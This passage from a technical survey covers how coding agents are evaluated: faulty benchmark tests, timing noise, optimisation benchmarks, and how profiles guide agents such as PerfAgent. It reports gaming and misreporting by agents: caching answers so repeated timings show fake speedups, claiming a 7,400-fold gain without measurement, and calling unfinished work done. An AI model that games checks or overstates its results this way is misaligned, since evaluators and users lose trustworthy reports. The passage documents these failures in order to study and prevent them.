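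Researchers have looked most closely for faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after experts screened out tasks with obvious problems. The researchers found many tests that accept incorrect code and many that reject correct code.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied 877 patches, written by three agents, that had passed the benchmark. When they ran all of each project's tests, not just the test files that SWE-bench uses, 7.8% of the patches failed.

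They also had a language model write tests to reveal differences between each patch and the developers' fix, and the tests found some in 29.6% of the patches. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The agent's patch disabled the check under that setting, so SymPy also accepted points that actually had imaginary coordinates.

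A patch that differs from the developers' fix is not always wrong, because the fix may include arbitrary choices. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches and judged 22 to be wrong, four right and 51 uncertain. If this sample is typical, about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every uncertain patch was wrong too, the share would be about 31%.

A similar audit of a newer model gave a result near the top of that range. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, whose patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of tasks. An auditing model then tried to write tests that each patch would fail but the developers' fix would pass. Patches for only 58.2% of tasks survived, so the audit rejected nearly a third of those that had passed the hidden tests. Some of the rejected patches may be valid alternatives, given how many differences Wang and colleagues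 could not classify.

Adding tests to close these gaps can create the opposite error, rejecting correct code. Wu and colleagues describe SWE-ABS, a project that added stronger tests to all 500 tasks. On 53 tasks, the new tests required details specific to the developers' fix, so the project revised or removed those tests. The corrected tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. The software that reads the results can also be at fault. In another project, UTBoost, repairing the program that interprets test logs changed the verdicts on 79 patches.

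In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI looked mainly for false rejections in 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI chose these tasks because the model struggled with them, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed.

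In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. For example, the tests for one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. A correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

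An agent can pass tests like these by luck or by having seen the original fix in training. OpenAI found evidence of such prior exposure in a task whose tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced that parameter. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, so a high score on this benchmark can partly reflect memory.

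OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, it estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too weak, and the engineers who reviewed the tasks flagged weak tests more than twice as often as OpenAI's AI-assisted review did. According to OpenAI, many of the problems arose because developers wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions that the agent never sees, and did not intend them to judge every possible solution.

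## Running time as feedback

A loop for improving speed has to time the program as well as test it. The mailing function's 1,250-fold speedup was obvious without statistics, but most gains are small enough to be confused with normal variation between runs. The harness therefore needs a way to separate real gains from chance.

### Measuring a gain

The measurement starts with a baseline, usually the running time of the unchanged program on a fixed workload. A needlessly slow baseline exaggerates every speedup, a recurring problem with code for graphics processors. The original and changed programs should run on the same machine with the same number of processor cores. Alternating between them helps because a temporary slowdown of the machine then affects both.

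The first run of a program is often slow because its files are still on disk and the processor's caches (small, fast memories close to the processor) don't yet hold its data. The harness therefore discards one or more warm-up runs and times each version repeatedly. These timings are only useful if the program does the work each time, but some agents have written programs that store the first answer and return it on later runs.

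In *SWE-Perf*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) time each version 20 times after a warm-up and remove outliers. They then work out how large a gain the timings can support by reducing all the old version's times by 1%, then by 2%, and so on. After each reduction they run a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the timings together and estimates how likely chance alone would be to put the new version so far ahead. They stop when that probability reaches 10% and take the last reduction before that as the change's gain. A change needs a gain above 5% to qualify.

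Suppose the old version takes 10.0 seconds on average and the new one 9.0, and both vary by about 0.3 seconds from run to run. The average time is 10% lower, but some of that difference could be chance. If the old times are all reduced by 8%, they average 9.2 seconds, which is still clearly above 9.0. If they are reduced by 9%, the gap is only 0.1 seconds, which chance could explain, so the credited gain is 8%.

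A threshold that is too low lets the loop accept changes that do nothing, while one that is too high makes it reject small gains that would have added up. Ten successive edits that each save 3% cut the running time by 26% in total, but a 5% threshold would reject every one.

### Why timings vary

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why the same patch can look faster in one test and slower in another. The operating system may interrupt a program to run something else. Earlier programs may have filled the caches with their own data, and other programs compete for access to memory. Processor models also differ in ways that suit some code better than others.

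More runs help average out interruptions, but they can't remove an influence that stays the same in every run. The classic demonstration is *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), in which Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues tested whether the compiler GCC produces faster programs at optimisation level O3 than at O2. They timed 12 C programs while varying the order in which the linker joined the compiled files and the size of the environment, a block of text settings that the operating system copies into memory when a program starts. Neither should matter, but both shift the addresses of a program's code or data, which can change how well they fit the processor's caches and other hardware.

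For one program, lbm, O3 looked anywhere from 12% slower to 9% faster, depending only on the length of a setting that the program never read. Each figure came from several runs that agreed closely, but repetition could not reveal the problem because every run in a group had the same memory layout and therefore the same bias. The effect on a typical program was smaller. On the newer of the two processors tested, the result moved by 1% with environment size and 2% with link order. On the older one, it moved by 4% and 8%.

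Mytkowicz and colleagues recommend measuring in many layouts. Using 484 combinations of link order and environment size, they found that O3 made another program, perlbench, 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3%. *Stabilizer* (2013) automates this idea by repeatedly moving a program's functions and data in memory while it runs. Across the whole benchmark suite, it found no difference between O3 and O2 that could be distinguished from noise.

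The exact percentages apply to processors of that time. But each edit to compiled code can still change its layout, so an agent may attribute a gain to the edit when it came from a change in memory addresses. If a 2% gain disappears when the files are linked in a different order, the edit probably didn't cause it.

### Choosing the fastest of ten useless edits

Selecting the fastest of several timings makes noise look like a speedup. Suppose an agent tries ten edits that don't affect running time, and the harness times each one once. The timings vary around the true time with a standard deviation of 3%. On average, the fastest of the ten is 1.54 standard deviations below the true time, so the best edit looks about 4.6% faster. In 39% of such batches, at least one edit appears more than 5% faster.

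If the harness averages 25 runs of each edit, the standard deviation falls by a factor of five (the square root of 25) to 0.6%, and the best edit looks only about 0.9% faster. This takes 250 runs instead of ten. Another method takes only 35 runs: time all ten edits once, then time the winner another 25 times and ignore its first result. Because the harness didn't use the new timings to pick the winner, they show no gain on average.

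Skipping this step can also hide real improvements. If the harness stores the winner's lucky time as the new baseline, a later edit that saves 3% will usually look like a slowdown.

A standard deviation of 3% is realistic for a measured speedup. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a verifier to measure the same finished programs repeatedly, and the speedup of a typical program varied by about 3%. They also timed the unmodified programs of all 32 tasks against themselves. These speedups should all have been exactly 1, but they ranged from 0.923 to 1.017.

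Faster programs can be harder to time. In one experiment, repeated timings varied by 3.5% for the original program and by 34% for an agent's optimised version. A harness that sets the number of repeats based on the slow baseline may therefore take too few measurements of the fast version.

### Replaying 740 optimisations

Benchmarks for this kind of work usually start from a change with which a developer made a real program faster. That change, called the reference patch, shows that an improvement is possible and sets a target for the agent. Three such benchmarks differ mainly in what they time:

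- GSO, by Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025), has 102 tasks from 10 projects. A language model wrote its performance tests, which also compare the program's output with the original's. An agent succeeds if its patch is correct and reaches at least 95% of the developer's speedup.
- SWE-Perf has 140 tasks from nine projects. It times the projects' existing unit tests, which take 0.28 seconds on average before the change.
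- SWE-fficiency, by Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), has 498 tasks from nine Python projects, including NumPy and pandas. People wrote a separate script for each task to measure speed, and the projects' own tests check correctness. The score for a task is the agent's speedup divided by the developer's. If the developer made the program 5 times faster and the agent 1.2 times, the score is 0.24.

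In July 2026 Chen and colleagues published an audit of all 740 reference patches. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. All four had 64 virtual processors and 256 gigabytes of memory. For each of the twelve runs, they checked whether the patch still met the benchmark's original rule for admitting the task.

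| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Original rule for the reference patch | Each test runs at least 1.2 times as fast (1.1 for tasks with few tests) | Credited gain above 5% on each test | Average saving above two standard deviations |
| Usable result in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Faster than the old code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Original rule met in all 12 | 39 | 11 | 411 |
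| Median change in running time | −54.2% | −0.03% | −56.0% |
| Median standard deviation across replays, in percentage points | 3.8 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The timings caused the large losses. The few patches without a usable result mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as missing files or a processor that lacked a required instruction.

SWE-Perf did worst, even though its results varied least between replays, because its typical patch had almost no gain to lose. The typical patch in GSO and SWE-fficiency cut the running time by more than half, so a shift of a few percentage points rarely turned a gain into a loss. The gap between the benchmarks is probably somewhat smaller than it looks in the table, because SWE-Perf's figure is the credited gain, which is a conservative measure, while the other two are plain changes in running time.

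Chen and colleagues suggest that the choice of tests is partly to blame. Developers write unit tests to check behaviour quickly, and such a test may spend little of its time in the code that the patch improved. Measurement noise may have contributed too. SWE-Perf was built from about 100,000 proposed changes by keeping those whose tests appeared to run faster, and a search that large will also keep some whose tests ran faster by chance.

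GSO fell from 91 to 39 for a different reason. Most of its patches did make the code faster every time, but a task fails the audit if any test drops below its required speedup in any replay. Even a task with a 97% chance of passing each replay would pass all twelve only 69% of the time, if the replays were independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may exclude usable tasks.

The audit is consistent with the benchmarks' own stability checks, because a result can be stable on one processor and still change on another. Ma and colleagues gave each process its own processor cores and memory, and found that SWE-fficiency scores varied by less than 0.5% between evaluations on one type of machine. Shetty and colleagues also saw speedups differ considerably between machines. But GSO's success rates did not change, because GSO times the agent's patch and the developer's patch on the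 same machine, which cancels much of the difference.

### How scoring rules change a ranking

Eight submissions appear on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency, all using the OpenHands harness but each with a different model. Chen and colleagues found that the two leaderboards order nine of the 28 possible pairs of submissions differently. GPT-5 came seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

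Part of the disagreement comes from how each benchmark combines its results. GSO counts successes, so a patch with 90% of the developer's speedup counts as a failure. SWE-fficiency uses a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/score over all tasks. Low scores dominate that sum. If an agent matched the developer on 497 tasks but got the minimum score of 0.001 on the last one, its overall score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33 instead of 1.

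A harmonic mean keeps a large speedup on one test from hiding a slowdown on another. Shetty and colleagues give the example of a patch that makes one test 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, while the harmonic mean is about 0.2. GSO uses the harmonic mean for this reason when it combines the tests within a task. In SWE-fficiency, however, an agent can get a very low score without slowing anything down. If the developer made a program 1,000 times faster and the agent left it alone, the agent scores 0.001.

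For each of the eight submissions, the ten lowest-scoring of the 498 tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its SWE-fficiency score. In the benchmark's best-known result, Ma and colleagues reported that the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 0.225 of the experts' speedup. But its median score was 0.986, so it almost matched the expert on a typical task, and a small number of very low scores lowered its overall score.

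When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum score for a task from 0.001 to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed rank, and Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third to first. They don't propose 0.5 as the correct value. A team that merges an agent's changes without review may want a score that falls sharply after a few bad cases, while a team that reviews every change may care more about the median. The scoring rule explains only part of the difference between the two benchmarks' rankings, because applying GSO's rule to both still left six pairs in opposite orders.

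The scores in the original papers are now out of date. The best agent in the 2025 GSO paper succeeded on fewer than 5% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41% by April 2026. The audit left 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks with reliable reference patches. On 384 of these, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the developer. Taking the best of ten favors the agents, partly because it selects for lucky timings, but the early finding that agents trail far behind experts no longer holds for most of these tasks.

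### More than one workload

An edit that speeds up one operation can slow down another. Adding an index, for example, can make searches faster but insertions slower, and a loop that times only searches will accept such an edit. *FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with 957 performance problems from 70 scientific Python projects, each with an average of about 265 workloads written by the projects' own developers. One problem, on three functions for handling angles in the astronomy library Astropy, has 59 workloads.

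Gains look much smaller when measured across so many workloads. On the 108 tasks in Sehgal and colleagues' test of agents, the developers' patches made the code only 1.10 times as fast on average. All seven combinations of model and harness also produced overall gains, but they did worse than the developers and handled trade-offs between workloads less well. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 Sonnet, so these results are only weak evidence about current agents.

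With so many workloads, false alarms add up, as they do with flaky tests. If each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly showing a slowdown, about 13 of 265 workloads will appear slower when nothing has changed. The harness therefore needs a stricter test for each workload or a second measurement of any that appear slower.

Small overall speedups are the most likely to include a slowdown on some input. In data from an earlier version of their benchmark, Liu and colleagues found that 102 of 342 correct programs that were faster in total were slower on at least one input, although some of the differences were small enough to be noise. All 107 programs that ran at least twice as fast had improved on every input.

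### Equally correct, but not equally fast

The most recent comparison of agents is the November 2026 version of Accelerate Bench. Its 32 tasks come from scientific programs, such as simulations of molecules, oceans and airflow. An agent has eight hours to make each program faster and can call a public test that rebuilds the program, checks its output and usually reports its running time. A private verifier then rebuilds the final version and times it on unseen inputs, many of them larger. An incorrect program scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of the original running time saved, so a program that runs twice as fast scores 50%.

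The 16 agents that Liu and colleagues tested each got between 26 and 32 programs right, but their scores ranged from 25.5% to 67.4%. On correctness alone, GPT-6.1 Terra would have ranked above Kimi K3, because it got all 32 programs right and Kimi K3 got 28, but it scored 37.9% to Kimi K3's 42.5%.

The two leaders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs. The other fourteen agents each did so on 8 to 17, and 125 of their 412 correct programs cut running time by less than a fifth. All sixteen had access to the same tests and timings, so the gap between them came from what each model and harness did with the results.

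Small gaps in this ranking mean little, because each agent had only one scored attempt per task. Measuring the same programs again moved an agent's overall score by about 1.5 points. Two agents made three attempts, and their scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points.

How much an agent gains by taking extra timings of its own is also unclear. In 480 earlier runs by five agents, the program ended up correct and at least 1.25 times as fast in 37.1% of the runs where the agent timed the program but did not profile it, compared with 11.5% of the runs where it did neither. Much of this gap came from differences between tasks and models. After adjusting for these, Liu and colleagues estimated that timing added 4.4 points to the score, with a margin of error that includes zero. The public test usually reported a running time, so few of these agents worked without any timing.

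Timings can also mislead an agent about which edits to keep, because an edit's effect on speed depends on the conditions under which the program runs. One build of the molecular simulator GROMACS, which used a particular set of processor instructions, ran 2.12 times as fast as the original with four threads but only 0.71 times as fast with one, so an agent that tested it with only one thread would have rejected it.

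Edits can depend on each other in the same way. In QiboTN, a simulator of quantum circuits, an agent changed the program to load some large libraries only when it needed them. On its own, this edit made the program 1.01 times as fast, well within the noise. Another of the agent's edits sent more circuits to a simulation method that didn't use those libraries. With that change in place, the library edit made the program more than six times as fast. A loop that tried the library edit first and kept only edits that produced a measurable gain would have discarded it.

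## Profiles as feedback

A running time shows whether an edit helped, but the agent still has to decide what to edit. A large program has thousands of functions, and most of them take so little time that speeding them up would barely reduce the total running time. A profile shows how much time each function takes, so the agent can focus on the few that take the most.

### What a profiler records

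The Python documentation's *profiling* page describes two ways of collecting a profile.

A sampling profiler records a program's call stack at regular intervals. The call stack is the current function and the chain of functions that called it. A function's share of the samples estimates its share of the running time. At 100 samples a second for ten seconds, a function that takes 20% of the time will appear in about 200 of the 1,000 samples, and the estimate will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the true value. According to the Python documentation for *profiling.sampling*, very short-lived functions can fall between samples and be missed. This rarely matters for speed, because a function that takes 0.1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of appearing in none of the 1,000 samples, but removing it would save only 0.1% of the running time.

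The other method is to instrument the program, which means adding code that records every function call and return. The call counts are exact, but the recording slows the program down. If a program makes ten million short calls and recording each one takes half a microsecond, the profiler adds five seconds. Python's instrumenting profiler, long known as cProfile, slows functions written in Python but not those written in C, so it can make the Python code look slower than it is. The documentation therefore recommends a separate timing tool for comparing speeds.

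Both kinds of profiler report a self time and a total time for each function. Self time covers only the function's own code, while total time also includes the functions it calls. In an invented example, a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 95 of them in a function that builds a monthly report. The report function's self time is only 5 seconds, because it calls a currency lookup 10,000 times and those calls take the other 90. The lookup has the highest self time, so an agent might try to speed it up. But if the report uses only 12 different exchange rates, it would be better to change the report function to look up each rate once, which would cut the 90 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

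### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup from improving one part of a program. If the part takes a fraction f of the running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a program takes 100 seconds and one part of it takes 80. Making that part ten times as fast cuts it to 8 seconds and the whole run to 28, a speedup of 3.6. Removing a different part that takes 10 seconds cuts the run to 90, a speedup of 1.1. An agent therefore gains far more from a decent improvement to the first part than from eliminating the second.

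The law also explains why an agent needs a new profile after each successful edit. Once the 80-second part takes 8 seconds, the 10-second part is the larger of the two and accounts for 36% of the remaining time. Removing it now speeds up the program by a further factor of about 1.6, although the same edit was hardly worth making before.

The formula assumes that the parts run one after another and that changing one doesn't affect the others. Programs that handle many requests at once can break both assumptions.

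### Agents often guess

Programmers have long known to measure before optimising, but agents don't always do it. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined GitHub pull requests that aimed to improve performance. Agents gave some evidence of a gain in 45.7% of their pull requests, compared with 63.6% for people. The agents' evidence was also weaker. Two-thirds of it was reasoning from the code alone, such as an argument that a new algorithm needs fewer steps. About 11% of all the agents' pull requests reported a benchmark result, compared with about 31% of the human ones. One agent claimed a 7,400-fold speedup without including any code to measure it.

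These figures cover only what the pull requests mention, so some agents may have measured without saying so. But results on optimisation benchmarks also suggest that agents have trouble finding the code to improve. Ma and colleagues found that agents often missed the code that the expert had improved, and preferred small edits suited to the given input over structural changes.

### How PerfAgent works

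*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three reasons why agents fall short of expert developers when they optimise large projects. Agents miss the bottleneck, especially when it lies in C code beneath several layers of Python. They stop at the first patch that passes the tests and runs noticeably faster. They also test too narrowly, so a fast patch can break code elsewhere in the project. The paper's harness, also called PerfAgent, adds one component for each problem to Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple existing harness.

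The first component gives the agent a summary of a profile before it starts work. PerfAgent runs the workload repeatedly for ten seconds under py-spy, a sampling profiler that can record C functions as well as Python ones. It discards samples from setup work, such as loading data, and groups the rest by function. For each function it lists the location, call stack, self time and total time, and it marks functions in outside libraries so the agent doesn't try to edit them. A separate call to a language model then condenses this list into a short description, because the raw output would fill much of the agent's prompt.

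The second component is a controller that takes over when the agent declares itself finished:

1. Apply the agent's patch and rebuild the project.
2. Run the relevant tests. If the build or a test fails, return the error to the agent.
3. If everything passes, time the workload and profile the new version.
4. Give the agent the speedup and the new profile summary, and ask it to continue.
5. After five submissions, or when the budget of $5 per task runs out, return the fastest patch that passed.

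The last step matters because an agent's final patch isn't always its best. The agent can try something risky in a late round, and the controller can still fall back on an earlier version.

The third component makes the tests in step 2 practical to run. A typical pandas task has about 130,000 usable tests, too many to run after every submission. PerfAgent uses a tool that records which code each test runs and selects only the tests that the patch could affect, about 4,700 on average for those pandas tasks. Before the agent starts, the harness also runs the suite five times in random order and drops every test that fails, so that flaky tests don't mislead the agent. The selection tool tracks only Python code, however, so if an agent breaks a C function, the tool may not select the tests that would reveal the error.

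### Five turns on one NumPy function

One GSO task asks for a faster version of `numpy.char.replace`, which replaces a piece of text in every string of an array. About 80% of its running time went on creating a temporary object in C for each string. cProfile can't see this, because it records only the Python layer. GPT-5.1, working in PerfAgent, submitted five patches:

1. The first profile pointed to the replace call and to a general-purpose routine that applied it to each string. The agent added a shortcut in C for the simplest kind of argument. The function became 1.40 times as fast as the original.
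2. The agent added a shortcut in Python that skipped a conversion step, which brought the speedup to 2.36.
3. The new profile still showed heavy costs from creating and tracking an object for each string. No change to the Python code or the general-purpose routine could avoid them, so the agent wrote a dedicated replacement routine in C. The speedup rose to 5.56.
4. The next profile identified a scan in the new routine that measured the length of every string. The agent removed it and reached 5.87.
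5. A further change brought the speedup down to 5.85, so the controller returned the fourth patch.

The third turn made the largest difference. By Amdahl's law, removing the 80% entirely would have made the function at most five times as fast, so the dedicated routine must have saved other work too. The choice between the fourth and fifth patches hardly mattered, because their times differed by about 0.3%, well within normal timing variation.

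OpenHands, Deng and colleagues' baseline harness, ran the same model on this task and stopped after its first shortcut. That patch was correct and faster than the original, so neither a test nor a timing gave the agent a reason to continue. The profile did, because it showed that part of the code still took a lot of time.

### What each kind of feedback added

Deng and colleagues ran versions of PerfAgent with some of the feedback removed to separate the effects of timing, tests and profiles. They used GPT-5.1 on GSO and on SWE-fficiency-Lite, a set of 100 randomly chosen SWE-fficiency tasks. In the table, a patch "matches the developer" if it is correct, reaches at least 95% of the developer's speedup and passes a check for reward hacking. All figures are percentages of tasks.

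| Feedback | GSO: correct | GSO: at least 1.2 times as fast | GSO: matches the developer | SWE-fficiency-Lite: correct | SWE-fficiency-Lite: matches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands baseline | 88.2 | 46.1 | 19.6 | 82 | 26 |
| Timing only | 91.2 | 67.6 | 29.4 | 80 | 46 |
| Timing and tests | 96.1 | 47.1 | 20.6 | 93 | 46 |
| Timing and profile | 95.1 | 70.6 | 34.4 | 83 | 57 |
| All three | 96.1 | 77.5 | 39.2 | 90 | 74 |

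Timing alone brought a large gain over the baseline, although part of it may come from the change of harness. Adding tests to the timing raised the share of correct patches on both benchmarks but did not improve speed. On GSO, the share of patches that matched the developer fell from 29.4% back to 20.6%.

The drop probably occurs because failed tests use up submissions and lead the agent to make smaller changes. When a patch fails a test, the controller returns the error without timing the patch, and the agent has used one of its five submissions. The easiest way to pass next time is to change less. Without a profile, the agent also can't tell whether an ambitious change was worth repairing or was aimed at the wrong function. Consistent with this explanation, adding tests cut the share of patches that made the code at least 1.2 times as fast from 67.6% to 47.1%. But Deng and colleagues did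 not test the explanation directly, and they ran each version only once. The drop it would explain amounts to nine of 102 tasks and didn't occur on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

Tests also helped the agent make code faster when it had a profile. On GSO, tests lowered the result by 8.8 points without a profile and raised it by 4.8 points with one. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, they made no difference without a profile and added 17 points with one. With a profile, the agent could attempt larger changes to the code that affected speed, then use test failures to fix those changes.

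These results suggest that an agent needs more than a reliable correctness check to improve code. In an optimisation task, the original program already passes every test, so a patch that changes nothing would pass even a perfect correctness check. The agent also needs timings to recognise an improvement, and a profile can help it find one.

Profiles depend on correctness checks. *SpecGen* (2026) studied agents that write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Profiling an incorrect kernel is pointless, since it may be fast only because it skips some of the work. Only 36.3% of attempts with GLM-5.1 and 40.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the correctness check and produced a profile, so the agent learned nothing about speed from the rest.

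The GSO results, broken down by programming language, support the view that profiles help by showing where a program spends its time. On the 42 tasks where the developer had changed only Python code, giving the agent a profile as well as timings raised the success rate from 45.2% to 47.6%, a gain of one task. On the 60 tasks where the developer had also changed code in C or another low-level language, the rate rose from 18.3% to 25.0%, a gain of four tasks. These numbers are small, but the full PerfAgent also edited low-level code on 48% of tasks, compared with 31% for the baseline.

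A profile describes only the workload it came from, so an agent can fit its changes too closely to that workload. The OpenHands baseline matched the developer on seven GSO tasks where PerfAgent did not. On three of them, PerfAgent's patch did well on the profiled workload but worse on the hidden ones. PerfAgent succeeded on 27 tasks that the baseline failed, so this drawback was modest.

### Extra attempts and instructions to profile

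PerfAgent gives the model up to five submissions, so its gains might come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback. To test this, Deng and colleagues ran the OpenHands baseline five times on each task and used the hidden tests to pick the best patch, which no real user could do. On GSO, the best of the five runs matched the developer on 26.5% of tasks at $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent did so on 39.2% at $2.88. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the best of five reached 68% at $9.91 per task, and PerfAgent reached 74% at $4.25.

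However, only part of PerfAgent's advantage on GSO comes from profiles. The version with only timing feedback scored 29.4%, which also beat the best of five. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, that version reached only 46%, well below the best of five.

Deng and colleagues tested a simpler approach: they put instructions for using a profiler in the prompt and let the agent decide when to run one. On GSO, the agent matched the developer on 16.7% of tasks, slightly below the baseline's 19.6%, but it made 67.6% of programs at least 1.2 times as fast, compared with 46.1% for the baseline. The instructions therefore led to more small gains but not to more expert-level ones. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, they raised the success rate from 26% to 44%, far below PerfAgent's 74%.

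Agents also differ in how well they use profiles. Deng and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, struggled to pick out the relevant information and turn it into working edits. PerfAgent raised Kimi-K2's success rate on SWE-fficiency-Lite from 22% to 32%, but on GSO the rate rose only from 3.9% to 5.9%, a difference of two tasks.

### When the agent stored the answer

With only timing feedback, PerfAgent at first appeared to match the developer on 62% of the SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks. A check for reward hacking flagged 18 of those patches, which lowered the figure to 44%. In 14 of the 18, the agent had stored a result or other state from one run for use in later ones.

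The benchmark's script repeats the same operation many times within one process and averages the times. If an operation takes one second and the script repeats it 100 times, a program that computes the answer once and returns the stored copy averages about a hundredth of a second. That looks like a 100-fold speedup, but a user who runs the operation once still waits a second. In one pandas task, the script repeatedly removed missing values from the same table, and the agent stored the cleaned table.

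Deng and colleagues changed the script to time only the first run and repeated the experiment. The number of flagged patches fell from 18 to 3. The share of tasks with a genuine match hardly changed, from 44% to 46%, so removing the shortcut did little harm to the agent's results.

This fix conflicts with the usual advice to discard the first run as a warm-up. First runs are noisier, but in these tests the added variation averaged less than 3% of the running time. A harness can avoid the conflict by giving the program new data on each run or starting a new process each time, though both make measurement slower.

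### Programs made of many services

PerfAgent profiles one program at a time. Many websites consist of microservices, separate programs that call one another over a network. A user's request may pass through a dozen of them, and a delay can come from how they interact.

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) built 65 tasks by adding known performance faults to seven such systems. An agent's score is the percentage of the added delay that it removes, and a patch that breaks the system or violates its rules scores zero. They ran nine combinations of model and harness three times each, and the best averaged 42.0. Of the 982 runs that scored zero, 48.7% produced working code that obeyed the rules but didn't make the system faster.

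In one of these failures, the agent read the right code but misjudged it. The added faults had raised the average response time of a media application from 30 milliseconds to 4,261. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found five small reads from a cache inside a lock, which lets only one request through at a time. It decided that the reads took little time and left them alone. Each read was fast, but every other request had to wait while one request made all five. After the agent's other edits, the average response time was 5,952 milliseconds. In another run, the same model and harness combined the reads into one and scored 100.

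Some profiles would not have shown this fault either. If 100 requests arrive together and each holds the same lock for one millisecond, the last one waits 99 milliseconds but uses almost no processor time, so a profile that counts only processor time leaves out the wait. The agent needs a profile based on elapsed time, or a trace that follows a request from service to service.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues then tested one combination, Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max, with a tool that ran load tests, profiled the system and collected such traces where they were available. The combination's average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, and the share of runs with any improvement rose from 45.6% to 58.5%. Scores fell on two of the seven systems, PetClinic and Pitstop, and stayed the same on a third.

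On a hotel booking task, the agent scored 0, 0 and 75.3 without the tool. In the first two runs, it read the code, concluded that the services were making too many small calls, and left a severe delay in a shared database unrepaired. With the tool, it compared response times of 22.2 seconds and 10.8 milliseconds and identified the database as the main problem. It fixed both faults in 14 minutes and scored 88.8.

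The experiment had only one run with the tool, which scored 47.7. That is well above the three runs without it, which scored between 37.9 and 40.2, but a second run with the tool could easily score lower. The gain may also come as much from timing the code as from profiling it, because the agents without the tool could run the supplied workload but nobody had told them to measure anything.

### Whether agents need profiles at all

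In *Busting performance issues, AI edition*, the blogger p403n1x87 tried to test whether profiles help an agent speed up a Python library called bytecode. Using a free model and profiles from the Austin sampling profiler, the agent raised the library's speed from 203 to 237 operations per second, or 17%, in about 15 minutes. The blogger then restored the original code and asked the agent to find improvements by reading it. The agent soon ran another profiler, cProfile, on its own initiative. After half an hour it had gained less than 5%, and the tests crashed when the blogger finally asked for them.

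Because the agent went looking for a profile, the post ended up comparing two profilers. It demonstrates Austin and covers one library, with one run of each kind. In the successful run, the agent also tested its changes as it went, at the blogger's request, which may explain why only the other run ended in a crash.

The strongest evidence against profiles comes from more recent models writing code for graphics processors. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rewrite 30 short C programs for an NVIDIA graphics processor. The agents first worked without a profiler. Seven models then repeated the tasks with NVIDIA's profilers available and mentioned in the instructions. In 63 cases, the agent used a profiler in the second run and produced a correct program in both runs. The second program was more than 10% faster in 23 of these cases and more than 10% slower in 22. Claude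 Opus 5.5 used a profiler every time, and of its 29 comparable programs, nine became faster and nine became slower.

Each model made only one attempt per program under each condition, and results can vary a lot between attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol ran a profiler on only one of the 30 programs, yet 18 of the other 29 were faster the second time. With that much variation, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not one as large as PerfAgent's.

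The type of task may account for much of the difference. An agent optimising a NumPy function has to find the slow code among thousands of files, some of them in another language. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' tasks, the whole program is a short piece of numerical code, so there is little to search. The hard part is choosing an algorithm and fitting it to the processor, and a profile helps less with that. The agents also worked from raw profiler output, without the filtering and summaries that PerfAgent provides. Nobody has yet tested PerfAgent's approach on large projects with models as strong as Opus 5.5.

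## How agents come to report unfinished work as done

Without an outside check, a coding agent decides for itself when it is finished, and it can be wrong in three ways.

An agent can stop early, for example by reading only 30 of the 40 files it was asked to review and then writing its report. It can also settle for a small gain, as OpenHands did with its single shortcut in NumPy. Or it can submit wrong work without detecting the error, which produces a silent miss.

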